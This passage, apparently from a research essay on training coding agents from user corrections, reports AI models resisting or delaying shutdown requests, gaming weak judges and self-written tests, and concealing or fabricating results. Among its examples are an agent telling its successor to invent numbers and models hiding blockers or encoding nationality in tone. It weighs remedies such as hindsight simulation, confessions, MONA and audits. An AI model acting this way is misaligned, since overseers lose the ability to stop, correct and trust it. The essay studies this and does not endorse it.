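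Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of programming tasks, and in 1.4% of trials on real developer sessions from SWE-chat. Rates varied much more between models than between datasets. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three datasets, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. In the SWE-chat sessions, Qwen carried on or tried to delay in 18.2% of cases after a plain "Stop now, please."

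Some of these refusals were probably reasonable caution about a forged request, but not all were. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check confirmed the request. The most common stated reason there, at 25.8%, was that the task came first. One model, Kimi K3, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its finished fix was still unsubmitted.

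Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23.0%, and Qwen's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. About three quarters of the failures in these runs were silent, meaning that the model kept working. Models have reason to be cautious about requests, since anyone can plant a fake one in a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 planted requests, while Qwen obeyed none.

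In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the off-switch puzzle without explaining the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got nearly the best possible safety score, 41.3, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing cell for an object to collect. When it froze, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on other puzzles, and the gap between reward and safe behaviour widened.

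Neither study trained a model on users' corrections, so neither can show that such training caused its results. Any reward for finishing tasks, even one based entirely on automatic tests, would also be expected to produce an urge to finish. Biyani and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, and they don't treat the stated reasons as proof of what drove the behaviour.

Their test also covers only what happens once a request arrives. They point out that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking. So would an agent that has learned to delete database columns without saying so, since it would still stop whenever a user told it to.

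## Reward designs meant to keep errors visible

Changing how training handles interruptions won't expose mistakes that the user never sees. To catch these, the reward has to use information beyond the user's first reaction. A company can get that information by waiting, asking the agent, or having someone else review the work.

### Longer feedback windows

The simplest change is to calculate the reward later. After a week, the reward for the invoice session would reflect the revert. The company could also score whether the agent's code is still in the project and whether it passes tests that the agent never saw.

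Waiting works badly for errors that surface slowly. In the example of the customer whose time zone is missing, suppose 30% of users complain immediately about code that stops with an error, while users of the code that assumes Tokyo time find 5% of the remaining wrong dates each week. After n weeks, they have found a share 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the wrong dates, which passes 30% only in the seventh week. Until then, the code that assumes Tokyo time gets a higher reward. Cursor completes a training cycle in about five hours, so after seven weeks the model would be some 235 versions further on.

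A company could give the agent a provisional reward immediately and correct it later. It could also train a second model to predict which edits users will eventually revert. But that model would learn only from errors somebody had found, and training the agent on its predictions would favour code that it rates too highly.

Code survival also overrates neglected work, because code stays in a project that nobody opens again. In the SWE-chat data, the sessions with the higher survival rate introduced more vulnerabilities per line. Rewarding survival doesn't penalize an agent for attempting only safe edits.

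Tests don't depend on the user's attention, but someone has to write them. Probably few live requests come with thorough tests, and an agent that writes its own can make them easy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, the model learned to write programs that passed easy tests. A company could have a different model write tests for a sample of live tasks and hide the tests from the agent. This would catch the kinds of errors those tests cover.

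### Showing people the outcome before they judge

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefit of a long window without waiting. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a model simulates what happens after the user acts on the AI's advice, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving a rating.

Liang and colleagues' main test was a shopping chatbot. Each customer needs one feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and either picks one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot has the full table of product features, but the customer can learn about them only by asking. They scored each outcome by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, buying a product without the needed feature scores −1, and buying a suitable one scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who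 pays $1,800 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,500 gets 0.83.

A large Llama model played the customers and simulated the outcomes, and its judgements were used to train the chatbot, a much smaller model called Llama-2-7B. When the simulated customers rated the conversation straight away, the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked, and average utility fell to −0.71, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. When they rated it after a simulated outcome, utility rose to +0.18.

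Replacing the simulator with the small model itself, which predicts outcomes less accurately, still gave +0.12. This fits the argument that a simulator's mistakes add noise but don't reward the chatbot for lying. The simulator can work without any record of the conversation, so a false claim about 8K doesn't change what the customer finds on opening the box.

Liang and colleagues also bound the error that remains when the evaluator sees only N steps of the future. In a comparison of two policies, the estimated difference in utility is off by at most

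$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor, as before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest reward a step can bring. If a step is one day, γ is 0.9 and the rewards span a range of 1, the bound is 3.1 for a ten-day window and 0.05 for a fifty-day window. That looks reassuring, but the bound shrinks only because the formula discounts late harm. An invoice that goes wrong 120 days from now counts for about three millionths of one that goes wrong today. The Chicago clock that is right in July and wrong in November would hardly register.

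Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 paid participants. The participants asked about products, read prepared answers from one of the two chatbots, and decided whether to buy.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
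| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on the immediate ratings would have found practically no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that didn't.

Code may suit this method better than shopping does, because running the program often produces the outcome. Before the programmer approves the time-zone edit, the tool could print sample invoices for customers in Tokyo and Chicago and for one with no time zone. She would probably spot the error in seconds. But something has to choose Chicago as a test case. It is also much harder to predict what a code change will do to a billing system over a year than to check whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues concede that a single simulated outcome may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

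The method also does little to discourage agents from avoiding work. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot received no hindsight penalty for wrongly discouraging someone from buying a suitable television. A coding agent would likewise receive no penalty for asking a needless question.

### Rewarding an admission separately from the work

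OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own faults. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a report called a *confession*. The report lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implied ones, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties and judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps the reward for cheating and gets additional reward for admitting it.

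Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the incentive with a hard programming task. If the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the reward model, cheating pays. Afterwards it can deny the cheating or admit it. If a denial convinces the confession judge with probability f and an honest admission convinces it with probability v, admitting earns more whenever

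$$v > f$$

An admission is usually easy to verify because it names one specific fault for the judge to check. So v can be high even when the judge is too weak to find that fault on its own.

OpenAI tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. The tasks asked for sentences of fixed lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. Its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, but they still improved until the model admitted nearly every failure.

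In a set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's definition, that seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of answers, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations, and if it broke them in 20%, it would have failed to confess 22%.

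Training seems to have done more to make confessions definite than to create them. Barak and colleagues compared a model before and after training. When it had misbehaved, the trained version more often stated that it had failed an objective, while the untrained version more often said it was unsure. The trained version looked worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, where it admitted giving wrong answers but often omitted the reason, a rule that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed.

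Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that training a model to admit its mistakes can also make it more honest on other tasks. They trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. Then they gave it secret objectives to pursue alongside ordinary tasks and questioned it. Its answers almost perfectly revealed whether it had a hidden objective, with an F1 score of 0.98 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). The original model lied and scored 0.

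In both studies the model had information about what it was hiding. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from models that were confused or hadn't noticed a mistake. The agent that added nine hours to every invoice was in the same situation. A confession might still have helped if it had listed "assumes that all customers are in Japan" among the judgement calls. The agent would have been more likely to list the code that fills in Tokyo time for a missing time zone, since it chose that default itself.

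The inequality also implies that confessions work less well when errors are hard to find. In those cases a judge has little reason to reject a report that everything is fine, so f approaches 1. If f is 95% and the judge accepts a frank admission 90% of the time, denial earns more reward on average. That wouldn't matter for a model that can't predict which denials the judge will accept, but more capable models should get better at predicting this.

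A coding tool would also have trouble keeping the two rewards apart. Suppose 5% of users complain about the Tokyo code when the agent says nothing and 80% complain when it confesses. If a complaint subtracts 1 from the reward for the whole session, confessing lowers that reward by 0.75 on average. The company would have to set the reward for the work before showing the user the confession. It could still use later complaints as instructions, because an instruction to look up the customer's country doesn't punish the agent for confessing.

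Recent incidents suggest that models don't always disclose their mistakes by default. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026) reports one from OpenAI's training runs, in which agents on long tasks write summaries for the model instance that takes over. An agent that couldn't find the data for a financial spreadsheet told its successor to invent plausible numbers and to mention the problem only if the user asked. If the system requested a confession after every task, that would count as asking. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes another case, in which a model failed to find earnings figures for a California county, made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source.

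OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes an evaluation called "Blocker Deception". The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Neither source attributes this to training on user corrections, and rewards for finishing tasks could produce the same behaviour.

### Judging each step without its consequences

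Agents can also hide errors over several steps. Early in a session, an agent might suggest automatic approval or write a test that only covers Japan, and it benefits later, when the user sees nothing to object to. A session-level reward gives those early steps credit for the user's silence.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to raise its own reward plus all the later ones, while MONA trains it only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

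$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the task. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but only through steps the overseer considers sensible at the time.

In one MONA experiment, similar to using a coding tool, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a small programming problem, and another model scored those tests for correctness but not for coverage. Gemini then wrote code, and its own tests scored the code. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same right answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the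 programs were better.

Suppose, for example, that thorough tests and trivial tests both get 0.9 for correctness, and the code then scores 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so trivial tests earn 1.9 and thorough tests only 1.4. MONA trains the test-writing step on the 0.9 alone, so trivial tests gain nothing. The method's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick. The experiment was artificial, though, with only two steps and a prompt that told the model it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

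In a coding tool, MONA would remove the reward for tiring the user out, moving risky work to the end of a turn, or talking the user into automatic approval. It wouldn't stop a hidden error that takes only one step. If the overseer approves an edit that relies on an unstated assumption of Tokyo time, the agent learns to write such edits. Farquhar and colleagues say that, for the same reason, MONA can't solve sycophancy.

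MONA also excludes much of the data that makes user corrections attractive. An approval shouldn't depend on what happened after the action, but reverts, pasted error reports and complaints all come after it. Like rewards that ignore interruptions, MONA gains safety by discarding information. The exception is the permission prompt, where a user who answers "no" judges a proposed action before it has any consequences. Auto mode removes that signal. Users answering prompts would still be weak overseers, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers approved.

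This puts MONA in conflict with hindsight feedback. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the summaries, in a dataset where using nationality raised the reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the model did it again when the researchers based approval on the outcome that a frozen copy of the model reached from the summary. They argue that hindsight feedback could fail in the same way.

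Which problem matters more depends on the agent. Hindsight helps when users can't foresee the consequences of a single edit, which is the better-documented problem in coding tools today. MONA helps against multi-step plans that no overseer would understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would rather monitor those systems more.

Building the overseer is a further problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated one of the original experiments, a grid puzzle in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera to collect the reward twice. Agents cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and never cheated after MONA training with a perfect overseer. When the overseer was a trained model, agents also never cheated, but they did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.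 These were small pilot runs, and longer training might close the gap.

### Fining concealment in a random sample

A company could also have experts review sessions at random and fine the agent for any error it concealed. Let ρ be the share of sessions under review, d the chance that a reviewer recognises concealment, and F the fine. If hiding an error saves the agent 0.2 in expected penalty, the fine outweighs the saving when

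$$\rho\, d\, F > 0.2$$

If reviewers check 2% of sessions, always find concealment and penalize nothing else, the penalty F must exceed 0.2/0.02 = 10, the same as the total for ten ordinary corrections at −1 each.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the errors that had passed the automatic checks. If reviewers catch concealment at that rate, the fine must exceed 17.5. If they also report concealment in 5% of sessions that contain none, the fine must exceed 19.2, because hiding then raises the chance of a fine by only 52 percentage points.

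False accusations do more harm than that figure suggests. If 1% of sessions contain concealment, about nine in ten penalties would fall on honest sessions, because they are far more common. Penalties spread evenly across honest sessions mostly add noise. But if reviewers are more suspicious of sessions in which the agent listed its doubts, the penalties train the agent to stop listing them.

With 100,000 sessions a day, having people review 2% of them for half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing 4% would halve the fine but double the staff. The company would also need customers' permission, because reviewers would be reading their private code. AI reviewers are cheaper and can find many of the bugs that people miss, but an agent trained against a fixed AI reviewer could learn what that reviewer overlooks.

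Large, rare penalties are also awkward to train on. Of every 1,000 sessions in which the agent hides an error, about 20 would lead to the penalty, and in the other 980 the agent would keep the reward it gains by hiding the error. If the training software caps the size of rewards and penalties at 5, the penalty can't be large enough to discourage hiding. A company could instead train only on the reviewed sessions. If reviewers caught every hidden error, the penalty would then have to exceed only 0.2, but 98% of the user data would go unused.

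The penalty must also depend on whether the agent hid the error. If reviewers apply the same penalty to every error they find, reported or not, the agent has a reason to make fewer errors, but hiding one still saves 0.2. Reviewers therefore have to decide whether the agent could have reported an error it left out. This is fairly clear for the missing time zone but not for the nine-hour edit. Reviewers may also miss subtle evasions, as the filter in the ticket-booking experiment did.

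### Measures that stay out of the reward

A measure is a useful check when it rises and falls with the quality of the work. Training on the measure weakens that link, because training can raise it in ways that don't improve the work. In the shopping study, for example, participants' immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47), but they did for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005). With about a hundred people per chatbot, the study could have missed a weak correlation in the first case.

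The same applies to monitors that look for bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist an antibiotic, since the faults that remain are those the monitor can't find. Their loan experiment is an imperfect illustration of this danger, because when they once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, the model still hid it in the tone. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

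A company can easily calculate from its logs the share of responses that contain an edit and the share that contain a question. These shares reveal an agent that attempts less, as Cursor found with Composer. To detect an agent that hides more errors, the company needs an error count that doesn't depend on users.

Such a count distinguishes cases that have the same correction rate. In the earlier example, corrections fell from 8 to 4 per 100 tasks whether errors fell from 20 to 10 or errors stayed at 20 and users noticed half as many. The ratio of corrections to errors stays at 0.4 in the first case and falls to 0.2 in the second. An expert review of 500 random sessions would measure an error rate of 20% to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to tell it from 10%. At half an hour per session, each check takes 250 hours, while using random review as a reward, through the system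 of fines, takes 1,000 hours a day. Reviewers who miss 43% of errors would still give a usable trend, provided the errors don't also become harder for them to find.

A measure kept out of the reward can still influence training if engineers use it to reject checkpoints. This influence is limited, because each pass or fail carries at most one bit of information and Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about five such decisions a day, whereas the reward shapes the model through every session it trains on. The influence grows when engineers change the reward in response to a measure, as Cursor did with the editing rate. After that, a steady editing rate is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

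The table shows how the remedies apply to the routes that lower the correction rate without making the agent's work more accurate. "Closes" means the agent no longer gains from the route, and "reveals" means the company can see it happening but still has to act.

| Remedy | Fewer attempts | Less visible errors | Errors that surface late | Persuaded users | Users who stop checking or leave | Tested on live users? |
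|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or reverts over a longer window | Open | Partly closes | Closes until the window ends | Partly closes | Open | Cursor measures survival on live users, but has reported no test of a longer training window |
| Tests the agent can't see or write | Closes, if unfinished work fails | Closes for what the tests cover | Closes for what the tests cover | Closes for what the tests cover | Closes for what the tests cover | No; used in simulated tasks |
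| Simulated hindsight (RLHS) | Open | Partly closes | Partly closes | Mostly closes | Partly closes | No; 200 paid participants |
| Confessions | Reveals | Reveals errors the model has noticed | Mostly open | Reveals false claims | Open | No |
| MONA | Depends on the overseer | Closes only plans that take several steps | Open | Closes only plans that take several steps | Partly closes | No |
| Random expert review with fines | Open, unless reviewers also fine skipped work | Closes, if the fine is large enough | Partly closes | Closes, if the fine is large enough | Mostly closes, except for users who have left | None known |
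| Measures kept out of the reward | Reveals, through editing and question rates | Reveals, through error counts | Partly reveals | Reveals, through error counts | Reveals, through error counts | Yes, for Cursor's editing rate |
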